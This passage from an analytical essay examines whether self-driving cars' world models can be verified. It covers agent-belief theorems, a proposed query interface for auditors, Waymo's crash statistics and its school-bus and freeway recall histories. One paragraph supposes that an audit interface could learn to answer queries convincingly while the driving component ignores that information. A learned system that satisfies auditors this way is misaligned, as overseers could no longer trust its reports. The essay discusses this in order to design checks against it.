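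The variant assumes that the agent plans consistently with what it knows, but a learned system may not. According to Beckmann and colleagues, the random-walk taxi network had a good map but lost track of its position on it. A tester who inferred its beliefs from its choices would underestimate what it had learned. The original theorem also proves only that the information is present in the agent's choices as a whole, not that the agent uses it to plan.

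### Randomised agents and hidden states

The conditions that the agent sees the full state and that its responses are deterministic look especially unrealistic for driving. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both.

A randomised agent may choose "at most 7" on some occasions and "more than 7" on others, so the tester has to look for the point where its *preference* switches. Regret must now be below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always achieves at least half of the best possible success, and its choices reveal nothing. For $n$ attempts, the new bound is

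$$|\hat{p}-p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{n}} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

Cifuentes illustrates this with the numbers used above (20 attempts, a probability of 0.35 and a regret of 0.2). A deterministic agent has to switch at 7, while the randomised one may switch at 6, 7 or 8. This roughly doubles the bound on the error, from 0.12 to 0.23. The new bound is loose for a probability of 0.35, but it still shrinks toward zero as the goals get longer.

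The same bound holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or even none of it, which Cifuentes calls counterintuitive. An agent that moves at random will eventually return to the right place and try again, however long that takes, and no strategy has a better chance of winning. The agent only has to know which bet to take at the start.

For the same reason, the result is weaker than it looks. The agent faces no penalty for taking a long time, and Cifuentes notes that adding one might make the theorem false. The goals also refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can reach a goal without being able to tell. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent in a world where every state looks the same could perform perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities. In a simulator, at least, the tester knows where the hidden worker is and can settle bets about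 him.

Cifuentes also shows that the bets can be much simpler. The goal "at most 7 times in 20" covers 137,980 sequences of success and failure, but for a deterministic agent, goals with just two alternatives are enough, and the error then falls nearly in inverse proportion to the length of the goals. In the merging example, the tester could first offer "the next driver lets you in" against "the next two drivers refuse". A perfect agent would take the second option, which has a 42% chance against 35%, and this implies that $p$ is below 0.38. If the tester adds a third refusal, the second option's chance falls to 27% and the agent switches to the first. These two choices place $p$ between 0.32 and 0.38, which is about as good as the result from the 20-attempt version.

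### A car is a different kind of agent

A passenger can give a self-driving car a destination, but not an instruction such as "let at most seven drivers in 20 wave you through, and flash your headlights if you prefer that". The passenger sets only the last step of an ordinary trip, and the software chooses the many steps before it according to its own criteria.

Those priorities make it harder to infer a car's beliefs from ordinary driving. Suppose a car in a simulator waits at the cones until the gap behind it reaches 40 metres, and then merges. The switch at 40 metres depends on the probability the car assigns to the van braking and on how heavily it weighs delay and risk. A car that refuses a merge with a 90% chance of success may underestimate that chance, or it may just be cautious. The theorem's two bets avoid this ambiguity because they are worth the same if won, so the choice between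 them depends only on the probabilities.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. A car that kills someone while merging can't return to the state it was in before. The theorem therefore doesn't cover irreversible outcomes, which safety rules exist to prevent.

The condition on competence is even harder to meet. Nobody has shown that any car has low regret over all compound goals of even modest depth. To measure regret, a tester would have to know the best achievable success on each goal, which already requires a good model of the road. To use the theorem to verify a car's model, a regulator would first need proof that the car is very broadly competent, and with that proof would hardly need to verify the model.

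In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that the condition cannot hold for goals of unlimited depth if the agent is deterministic, chooses by the current state alone, and is less than perfect at some goal. For example, if an agent reaches a goal 99% as often as the best possible agent, it will succeed at most 37% as often when the tester asks it to reach that goal 100 times in a row, returning to the start each time. More repetitions push this figure toward zero. Longer goals give the tester more precision, but they also give the agent more chances to fail.

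The method also requires many questions. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. At 20 attempts each, an efficient search needs about five questions per probability, or 10,000 total. With 1,000 states, still far too few to describe a street, it would need 25 million. An auditor could automate the questions, but somebody would still have to define the states.

### A query interface for auditors

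The method recovers one probability at a time, though, so an auditor doesn't need the whole model and could ask only about the situations that matter most. A regulator could require the maker to supply the released driving software in a simulator, with an interface that accepts a scene and two outcomes and returns the software's choice between them. With two to five questions per probability, an audit of 200 predictions about merging cars and hidden workers would take at most 1,000 questions.

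Lu and colleagues have developed a version of such an audit for their simplified worlds. The tester picks a transition whose true probability is known, asks the agent to choose among a series of bets about it, and checks whether the choices are consistent with that probability. If they are, the tester certifies the transition, and the method limits the error in the agent's implied estimate. If they aren't, the tester reaches no verdict on that transition, because either bad planning or a bad model could be responsible. They call the audit "scoped" and don't present it as a guarantee for the agent as a whole.

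A test of this method used a maze with 625 positions. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when these were placed at certified transitions. With a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it moved erratically and often got stuck in a loop. This is encouraging, but the agent again planned from an explicit model.

The difficulty of building the interface depends on the car. If the software already computes the chance that the van will brake, the maker can report that number without anyone offering bets. An end-to-end network usually has no input for a goal like "the van brakes at most 7 times in 20". The maker would have to add one and train the network to respond to it, so the auditor would be testing a different network from the one on the road. Worse, the added part could learn to answer questions well while the part that steers doesn't use that information.

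An auditor can guard against this by comparing the answers with the driving. If the van in the simulated scene starts to slow, the software should bet more heavily on being let in, and the car should accept a smaller gap. If only the bets change, the interface is probably not reporting the model that drives the car. The auditor would also have to choose new scenes for each audit, or the maker could prepare for the questions.

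The auditor also needs to know the true probabilities, which are scarce outside simulators. A programmer sets how often the van gives way in a simulator, but that figure may not match real traffic. If the programmer chose 35% and real drivers on that road give way 60% of the time, a car that had learned the correct figure would fail the audit. For merging, the auditor could take the figure from recorded traffic, but recordings of workers stepping out from behind diggers are much rarer. Without a trusted figure, Lu and colleagues' method cannot certify the car's prediction.

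## What Waymo's crash record can and cannot show

A regulator could avoid these difficulties by ignoring the car's world model and counting its crashes. If driverless cars hurt far fewer people than human drivers do, it may not matter what their software represents or whether anyone can read it. Waymo is the best test of this idea because it has the longest driverless record and publishes its mileage.

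### The case for judging by results

Society already judges many things by their results. Insurers set premiums from claims, without examining how drivers think. Regulators approve medicines that pass clinical trials even when nobody fully understands how they work. A rule requiring a readable model could even lead to more deaths if it kept a safe car with an opaque network off the road and allowed a more dangerous car whose modules an engineer could inspect.

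Delay can also cause harm. When its cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented one serious-injury crash every eight days. On that estimate, taking the fleet off the road for a year while auditors studied its network would lead to about 45 more such crashes. Waymo also cites a modelling study by the research institute RAND, in which deploying slightly safer cars now prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

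Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway safety offices, similarly told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by consistent data over millions of miles, not by "a single viral video".

The record also addresses part of the worry raised by the taxi experiment, because Waymo's cars drive on real streets, where they face detours every day. Waymo points out that its cars drive millions of miles a week and regularly encounter pedestrians coming out from behind parked cars. A car that kept no track of what it couldn't see would probably hit many of those pedestrians.

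### 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars were in, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

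| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

Chance affects the estimate for serious crashes more because there are fewer of them. If the human figures are exact, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99% for serious crashes and from 79% to 85% for injury crashes.

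The human figures come from police reports and state mileage data, and Waymo takes several steps to make them comparable:

1. It counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. When two human drivers collide, that is one crash but two crashed vehicles, whereas a Waymo crash usually involves one Waymo. Nationally, human drivers had 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, so the wrong unit would nearly halve the benchmark.
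2. It includes only passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, and leaves out freeways.
3. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Location makes a big difference, since the adjusted human injury-crash rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.
4. It raises the injury benchmark because police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes.

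The last step is the easiest to dispute, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day. In a separate study, Waymo found that human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m., so the comparison may be unfair to its cars if they drive more at night than the average driver does.

Waymo's researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the first 56.7 million miles and splits the crashes into eleven types. In the newer data, the biggest improvement is at intersections, with 15 injury crashes against 404 expected. There were 7 pedestrian injury crashes against 93 expected. The improvement is smallest for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 injury crashes against 169 expected,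 and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### Independent checks

Waymo counts the miles, writes the crash reports and runs the comparison, so outside checks are important. The most thorough is a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed the reports on 977 incidents involving highly automated vehicles from mid-2021 to the end of 2024. For each incident, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on the side.

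By that standard, Waymo had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The IIHS researchers still depended on Waymo's mileage and on descriptions written by the companies, but they judged the crashes themselves and built their own human benchmark.

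In San Francisco, the IIHS benchmark for human drivers is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, about a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because IIHS used the whole urban area and Waymo gave more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive. Waymo's injury crash rate was 76% below even the IIHS benchmark, so the choice of benchmark affects how large the benefit is more than whether there is one.

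Another objection is that many of the cars are empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes, 31 involved an empty car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes across several companies, compared with 66% of crashes of human-driven cars. The share was 44% when the driverless car was occupied, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is fairly convincing, though it doesn't give the size of the effect on injuries.

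The average human driver is also a low standard. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted people, and Teoh and colleagues at IIHS warn that beating it doesn't by itself make a car safe. The benchmark also includes old cars, but that matters less, because Waymo had fewer insurance claims than recent cars too. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven cars.

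This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where they operate. No other company publishes enough mileage for the same comparison, so a regulator who relied on results alone would have little evidence about other companies' cars.

The record is less informative about the car's world model. Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across the other's path is less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. To turn safely across oncoming traffic, a driver has to predict where the other cars will be. But a car could also achieve a lower share by waiting for very large gaps or choosing routes with fewer such turns.

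### The rule of three

Deaths are so rare that even a perfect record proves little at first. Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The chance of having none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

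After $n$ miles without an event, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below $3/n$ per mile, a bound known as the rule of three.

The US traffic death rate has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, estimated 1.20 for 2024. A fleet would need to drive 250 million miles without a death to show a rate lower than 1.20.

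Kalra and Paddock made this calculation famous in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report. They used the death rate at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and got 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed twelve and a half years to drive that far. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before they put cars on sale. Waymo had driven almost exactly 275 million miles by June 2026, but it did so by carrying passengers, after it had decided to deploy. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet would need 8.8 billion miles to estimate its death rate to within 20%, which would take Waymo about 42 years at 4 million miles a week.

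IIHS found no fatal crash involving a driverless Waymo through the end of 2024. For zero fatal crashes in 50 million miles, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same places were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national death rate partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. A fleet with the human rate would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and have a one-in-three chance of none.

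The count of fatal crashes stayed at zero until January 2025, when a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. With one event, the rule's upper bound becomes about $4.7/n$, and with two it is $6.3/n$. Over 271.3 million miles, the bound is 1.7 per 100 million miles for one fatal crash and 2.3 for two, compared with the human figure of 2.2. A single crash, even one that the Waymo did nothing to cause, can therefore decide whether the data show an improvement. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough to test for a difference in deaths, and it groups deaths with serious injuries.

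### A mistake the car makes every time

An average can also hide a complete failure. The rate of injury crashes is a sum over all the situations that a car meets:

$$\text{rate} = \sum_i f_i\, q_i\, c_i.$$

Here $f_i$ is how often situation $i$ comes up per mile, $q_i$ is the chance that the car mishandles it, and $c_i$ is the chance that this mistake injures someone. Suppose a certain kind of lane closure comes up once in a million miles and the car mishandles it every time ($q = 1$). Over Waymo's 271 million miles, the car would meet this closure 271 times and make 271 mistakes. The table adds the injuries from these mistakes to Waymo's published injury rate.

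| Mistakes that injure someone | Extra injury crashes | Rate per million miles | Reduction against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.67 | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 3 | 0.68 | 82% |
| 1 in 10 | 27 | 0.77 | 80% |
| All | 271 | 1.67 | 56% |

Even in the last row, a fleet that injures someone at every such closure would have less than half the human crash rate. In the second row, nobody could detect the problem from the totals, because chance alone moves a count of 183 by about 27 in either direction.

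Judged by the present injury total, a mistake that injures someone once in 100 tries, in a situation that comes up once in a million miles, isn't worth worrying about. But $c$, the chance that the mistake injures someone, depends on circumstances that have nothing to do with the car's competence. A car that drives into a closed lane hurts nobody if no workers are there. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that in late 2026 the state barred Waymo from its freeways over incidents that, by the company's account, involved no injuries or collisions. Those incidents would not count toward a crash total.

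### The heavy tail

So far the example has one bad situation. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Koopman worries that there may be a huge number of them, each too rare for developers to find by driving.

Two cars could each meet a situation they can't handle once in a million miles on average, yet differ in how much their developers can learn from more driving. For the first car, there are 10 such situations, and each comes up once in 10 million miles. After 271 million miles, its developers have seen each one about 27 times and can fix them all. For the second car, there are 100,000 such situations, and each comes up once in 100 billion miles. Its developers also see about 271 failures, but nearly all are different, and fixing every one still leaves the car with 99.7% of its original failure rate. The second car's failures have a heavy-tailed distribution, and more driving hardly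 reduces the number left to find.

This arithmetic assumes that each fix covers only one situation. A good world model is valuable because it can let one fix cover many. A driver who understands that a worker may be behind a digger doesn't need a separate lesson for a skip, a parked lorry or a carnival float. It is hard to tell from a crash count whether a learned network generalises like this.

A good reply to Koopman, though, is that a crash record includes crashes from every cause, even causes nobody has thought of. The second car's 271 failures count in its record just as the first car's do. Waymo has had three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, so the 95% upper bound on its rate from all causes is about 0.03 per million miles. The human rate is 0.21. However many kinds of rare situations there are, they haven't caused many serious crashes on these streets.

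The reply works best for situations that affect one car at a time. The calculation treats each mile as an independent trial, but every Waymo on a given release runs the same software, and a city-wide power cut would put hundreds of cars in the same unfamiliar situation at once. If a kind of disaster happens once in twenty years, two or three years of driving probably won't include it, no matter how many cars are on the road.

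### New roads

A crash record also applies only to the kind of roads where it was collected. When a company moves its cars to a new operating domain, $f$ and $c$ change even if the software doesn't. In the example above, suppose the lane closure is 100 times as common on freeways, and that higher speeds raise the chance of an injury from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. The mistake that added 0.01 injury crashes per million miles on city streets would add 10 on freeways, more than twice the human rate on city streets.

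Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison because its cars haven't driven enough miles there, so the 271 million miles are not evidence about freeways. They also don't cover snowy cities. In the IIHS data, nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) say the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

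Waymo's record in several cities gives some reason for confidence about the next one. By Waymo's figures, its cars had a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers in all five cities, with reductions ranging from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. IIHS found a rate 3% higher than human drivers' in Austin, but that rate was based on only two crashes. The evidence is weaker for very different driving conditions, such as snow or freeways, and Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations.

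### New software

An update changes $q$, the chance that the car mishandles each situation. Retraining can improve a network overall but make it worse at handling one kind of lane closure, and data from the old version's miles would not show this. Yet Waymo pools all its driverless miles from every release. It argues that smaller groups would have less statistical power, and that researchers commonly pool versions when they study safety features such as automatic braking.

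Pooling crash data across software versions is reasonable if the question is whether Waymo tends to release safe software. A 2017 paper by IIHS researchers found that the cars of Google's earlier self-driving programme had a crash rate 64% below human drivers', and the latest study puts Waymo's rate 68% below. The advantage lasted through many software updates. This is stronger evidence about the company's engineering and pre-release checks than about the program in the car today. Waymo makes a similar distinction. It uses a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to decide whether a release is safe enough, and uses the crash record to check afterwards that this process works.

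The mileage needed to evaluate a single release depends on the type of crash. At 4 million miles a week, about 14 million miles without a serious crash, or less than a month of driving, could be enough to show that a new version has a lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers. Showing the same for fatal crashes would take about 136 million miles, or eight months without a fatal crash or another update.

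Suppose the update was meant to fix the lane closure that comes up once in a million miles. In the update's first four weeks, the whole fleet would meet that closure about 16 times. Even if somebody recorded all 16 and the cars handled every one correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 17%.

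## Stopped school buses: checking whether a repair worked

When a school bus in Texas stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a hinged stop sign) out, other drivers must stop and wait, because children may be about to cross. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past such buses. Waymo found a cause, updated its software and issued a recall, which is a formal notice of a safety defect to the regulator, NHTSA. Its cars then passed more stopped buses, and a year later NHTSA was still trying to find out whether the repair had worked.

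### A change in prediction

The case began with a video of a driverless Waymo passing a stopped school bus in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. The car came out of a side street to the right of the bus, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued down the road past the extended stop arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) opened a federal investigation on 17 October and cites a single media report. The agency thought earlier incidents were very likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

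In October, Waymo's engineers also looked into why its cars were passing stopped buses more often. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's explanation:

1. The software has features that keep the car from holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses.
2. A release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do.
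3. After that change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
4. The car then drove on to clear the way, although the bus still had its signals on.

Waymo sent an update to the affected cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which it owned and had already repaired. It linked the fault to 12 traffic citations but no collisions, so its crash totals couldn't have revealed the problem.

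If this account is right, the software had recognised the bus and begun to obey its signals, but its prediction was wrong. According to Waymo, the update changed how the car acts on that prediction, so that clearing the way no longer takes priority over waiting for the bus. Waymo didn't say whether it had also corrected the prediction. If it hadn't, the same error could still affect the car near a city bus or a fire engine, which have no stop arm to signal that the car must wait.

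### Cameras on 519 buses

Most of the public evidence came from Austin, where the school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. The district's assistant police chief said staff discovered the violations on the stop-arm video and bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Drivers also have children to watch, so they may not notice which cars go past.

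In November, the district wrote to Waymo about 19 illegal passes and asked it to keep its cars off the road during school pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo refused. The head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo, citing the district's count and asking whether the company had a fix and planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). NHTSA was following up a news report and the district's letter, as no regulator's test had uncovered the fault.

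Waymo had linked only 12 citations to the fault, so at least seven of Austin's 19 passes were not linked to it. Some may not have led to a citation, and others may have had a different cause.

The cameras are good evidence because the car's maker doesn't control them. They film any car that passes, including those with human drivers, and show whether the stop arm was out at the time. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all vehicles, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before the cameras were installed.

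Waymo's share of that total is tiny, but so is its share of Austin's traffic. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. To check this, an outsider would need to know how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each met a stopped bus, and how often each drove past one.

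### Passes after the update

The district told Waymo that five of the 19 passes had come after 5 November, when the company wrote that software updates were in place. The district's lawyer concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". That conclusion was premature, because some cars didn't receive the update until 17 November. This delay is a less likely explanation for a pass on 1 December, which the district described in a Reuters report in the AI Incident Database.

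In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, described it as a further test of the software. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quotes a statement in which Waymo called it data collection on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests the company also wanted to check how its cars read the signals. Hafezizadeh said two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the district had counted 24.

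The best-documented of these happened on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A bus had stopped on an undivided road in Austin to pick up students. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

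Five human drivers also passed the bus at that stop, one of them behind the Waymo. The Waymo at first did better than they did. It stopped, and it registered that it was unsure, which is the fourth part of the working definition of a reasonable model. Then, as in the 2021 lane closure, a person gave it a wrong answer, and it drove past the bus.

The November update dealt with cars that moved to clear the way, so it probably couldn't have prevented this. The event is evidence that Waymo's service as a whole still failed to wait reliably for school buses, but not that the specific fault in the recall remained. The NTSB is still investigating and hasn't determined a probable cause or reported how often remote assistance was involved in the other passes.

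On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. A recall query examines whether a recall fixed the defect, and opening one doesn't mean the agency has found that the repair failed. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo completed the remedy, and that the agency will look for their causes.

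Knowing that "most" incidents came after 17 November 2025 also doesn't show whether the weekly rate rose or fell. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before that date, while the period afterwards included roughly 35 weeks of school. If NHTSA had counted 40 incidents, a split of 18 before and 22 after would mean the weekly rate fell by about 70%, while a split of four and 36 would mean it more than doubled. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) found that the query document marks the total as confidential and shows only eight citations from Austin. Even with the total, an analyst would have to allow for the fleet's growth and for people looking harder for incidents once the story was in the news.

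### Telling the causes apart

A pass could have at least four causes, and each calls for a different repair.

| Cause | What a bus camera would show | What the car's records would show | A test that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software didn't recognise the bus | The car passes without slowing for it | No school bus among the detected objects | Vary the make, angle and distance of the bus |
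| The software misread the signals | The car may slow or stop, then goes | A school bus with its signals recorded as off | Keep the bus the same and vary its lights and the sunlight |
| The software applied the rule wrongly | The car slows or stops, then goes | Active signals, and a decision to clear the way | Vary whether the car is in anyone's way |
| A remote assistant answered wrongly | The car stops, waits, then goes | The question, the answer and their times | Show other assistants the same footage |

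A camera on the bus can help identify cars that never recognised it, but any of the other three causes could make a car stop and then go. Hafezizadeh said that Waymo's cars treat a school bus like a stop sign, and that some don't stop at all. Stopping and then going fits Waymo's explanation. Cars that didn't try to stop don't fit it well, since the recall covers cars that were "stopped or stopping" for a bus, so there was probably more than one fault.

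The causes can also combine. For the 12 January incident, the repair Waymo needs to make depends on the probability the software had assigned to the signals being active before it asked. If that was 95% and the car still followed the "No", Waymo needs to change how much weight the car gives to advice. If it was 50%, Waymo also needs to improve how the car reads the lights.

NHTSA has the legal power to demand the records that would answer this. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December, it asked Waymo for:

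- video of each incident, alongside the car's planned path and its predictions of where other road users would go
- a brief explanation of the software's decision, with further views of its perception and planning if the video didn't make the behaviour clear
- footage of any remote assistance, and the criteria for letting a car proceed past a stopped bus
- the company's method for detecting and classifying stopped school buses.

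This goes well beyond a behavioural test. Waymo faced fines of up to $27,874 a day for each failure to respond. But outsiders may see little of what the agency receives. In a separate investigation into a Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica, the public copy of Waymo's reply is blank where the company should explain how its approach to school zones varies from place to place.

### How many buses would be enough?

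To show with 95% confidence that a repaired car passes fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped buses, a regulator would need 2,995 encounters without a failure (about 3,000 by the rule of three). This is the smallest $n$ for which $0.999^n \le 0.05$. Each failure would increase the number of encounters needed.

| Failures observed | Encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
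| 5 | about 10,500 |

The parking-lot session couldn't have provided nearly enough encounters. If each of the two cars had passed a bus every two minutes for four hours, that would have been 240 encounters. Handling all of them correctly would have shown only that the failure rate for buses in a parking lot was below about 1 in 80.

A fleet on the road can collect the evidence much faster. If Waymo's cars met 2,000 stopped buses a week, for example, they would reach 2,995 encounters in less than two weeks of school. But a standard of 1 in 1,000 would allow two illegal passes a week, and a regulator might reasonably want a stricter one. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 encounters, or 15 weeks.

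NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, but the real number doesn't appear to be public.

Even a published total could mislead if most encounters were easy. Suppose the update was meant to fix a situation that arises in only 1 in 50 encounters, where the car might seem to be blocking the bus. Then 2,995 encounters would include about 60 of that kind. Even if the cars handled all 60 correctly, their failure rate in that situation could still be almost 5%. Waymo could learn more from its data by replaying recordings of these encounters in simulation, with the software from before and after the update. This would test the repair directly, but it wouldn't test the remote assistants.

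### No citations since March

Waymo replied to the recall query that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations could be good evidence. About 20 weeks of school fell between the end of March and early November, so Waymo's cars would have had to meet about 150 stopped buses a week, or 30 each school day, to reach 2,995 encounters. That seems plausible in a city with cameras on 519 buses.

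But passing a stopped bus leads to a citation only if a camera records it and somebody reviews the footage and sends a ticket, so the 30 buses a day would all need working cameras. A clean record since March would also be evidence only about the software Waymo has used since then. If later changes produced that record, the November update could still have been inadequate.

Waymo's own count of encounters can also be too low. A car that doesn't recognise a stopped school bus won't record that it met one, so the encounter will be missing from both the failures and the total. To check for this, someone would have to search a sample of Austin's bus-camera footage for every Waymo that met a stopped bus, including those that waited properly, and match each one to the company's records. The share missing from those records would show how often the cars had failed to recognise a stopped bus.

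## Closed lanes, police officers and floods: situations a human driver would handle

Waymo's cars began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, but they kept driving into work zones. As with the school buses, Waymo updated its software and more incidents followed. This time, though, a California regulator banned the cars from the state's freeways, a year after the service began, and left it to Waymo to show that its next repair works.

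### From Phoenix to the state ban

The first six incidents were in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars didn't recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into scheduled work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes where construction was under way. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Elliot Slade described a ride he took that month. He saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and then the car sped up. Police chased it, and it eventually turned off into a residential neighbourhood.

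Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. The first version of the recall report, which NHTSA received on 17 June, promised software improvements in general terms. The amended version of 2 July is more specific. The new software was meant to:

- recognise freeway work zones better
- give them more priority over other freeway hazards
- slow the car when it detects that it may be in one
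- respond better to emergency vehicles there.

Waymo also changed how it identifies planned work zones and made more remote assistance available to cars that enter them. Waymo says its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, though Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July. All of Waymo's driverless cars had the new software by 29 June.

The incidents resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo's later recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. According to the state's account in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, three cars entered a work zone on 5 November, so the three incidents on 9 November appear to be separate from that event.

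On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV also said the November incidents came despite an earlier restriction and after the corrective actions that followed the May incidents. The ban applies to both of Waymo's permits, for deployment and for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

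Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 19 November, it filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. At the end of November, the cars were still off the freeways and Waymo was working on a remedy.

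### Two faults behind the same swerve

Waymo's June report leaves open whether the cars failed to recognise the work zone, gave too much priority to other hazards, or both. The field for describing the cause is blank in both versions. This matters because only a failure to recognise the zone would necessarily be a fault in the world model.

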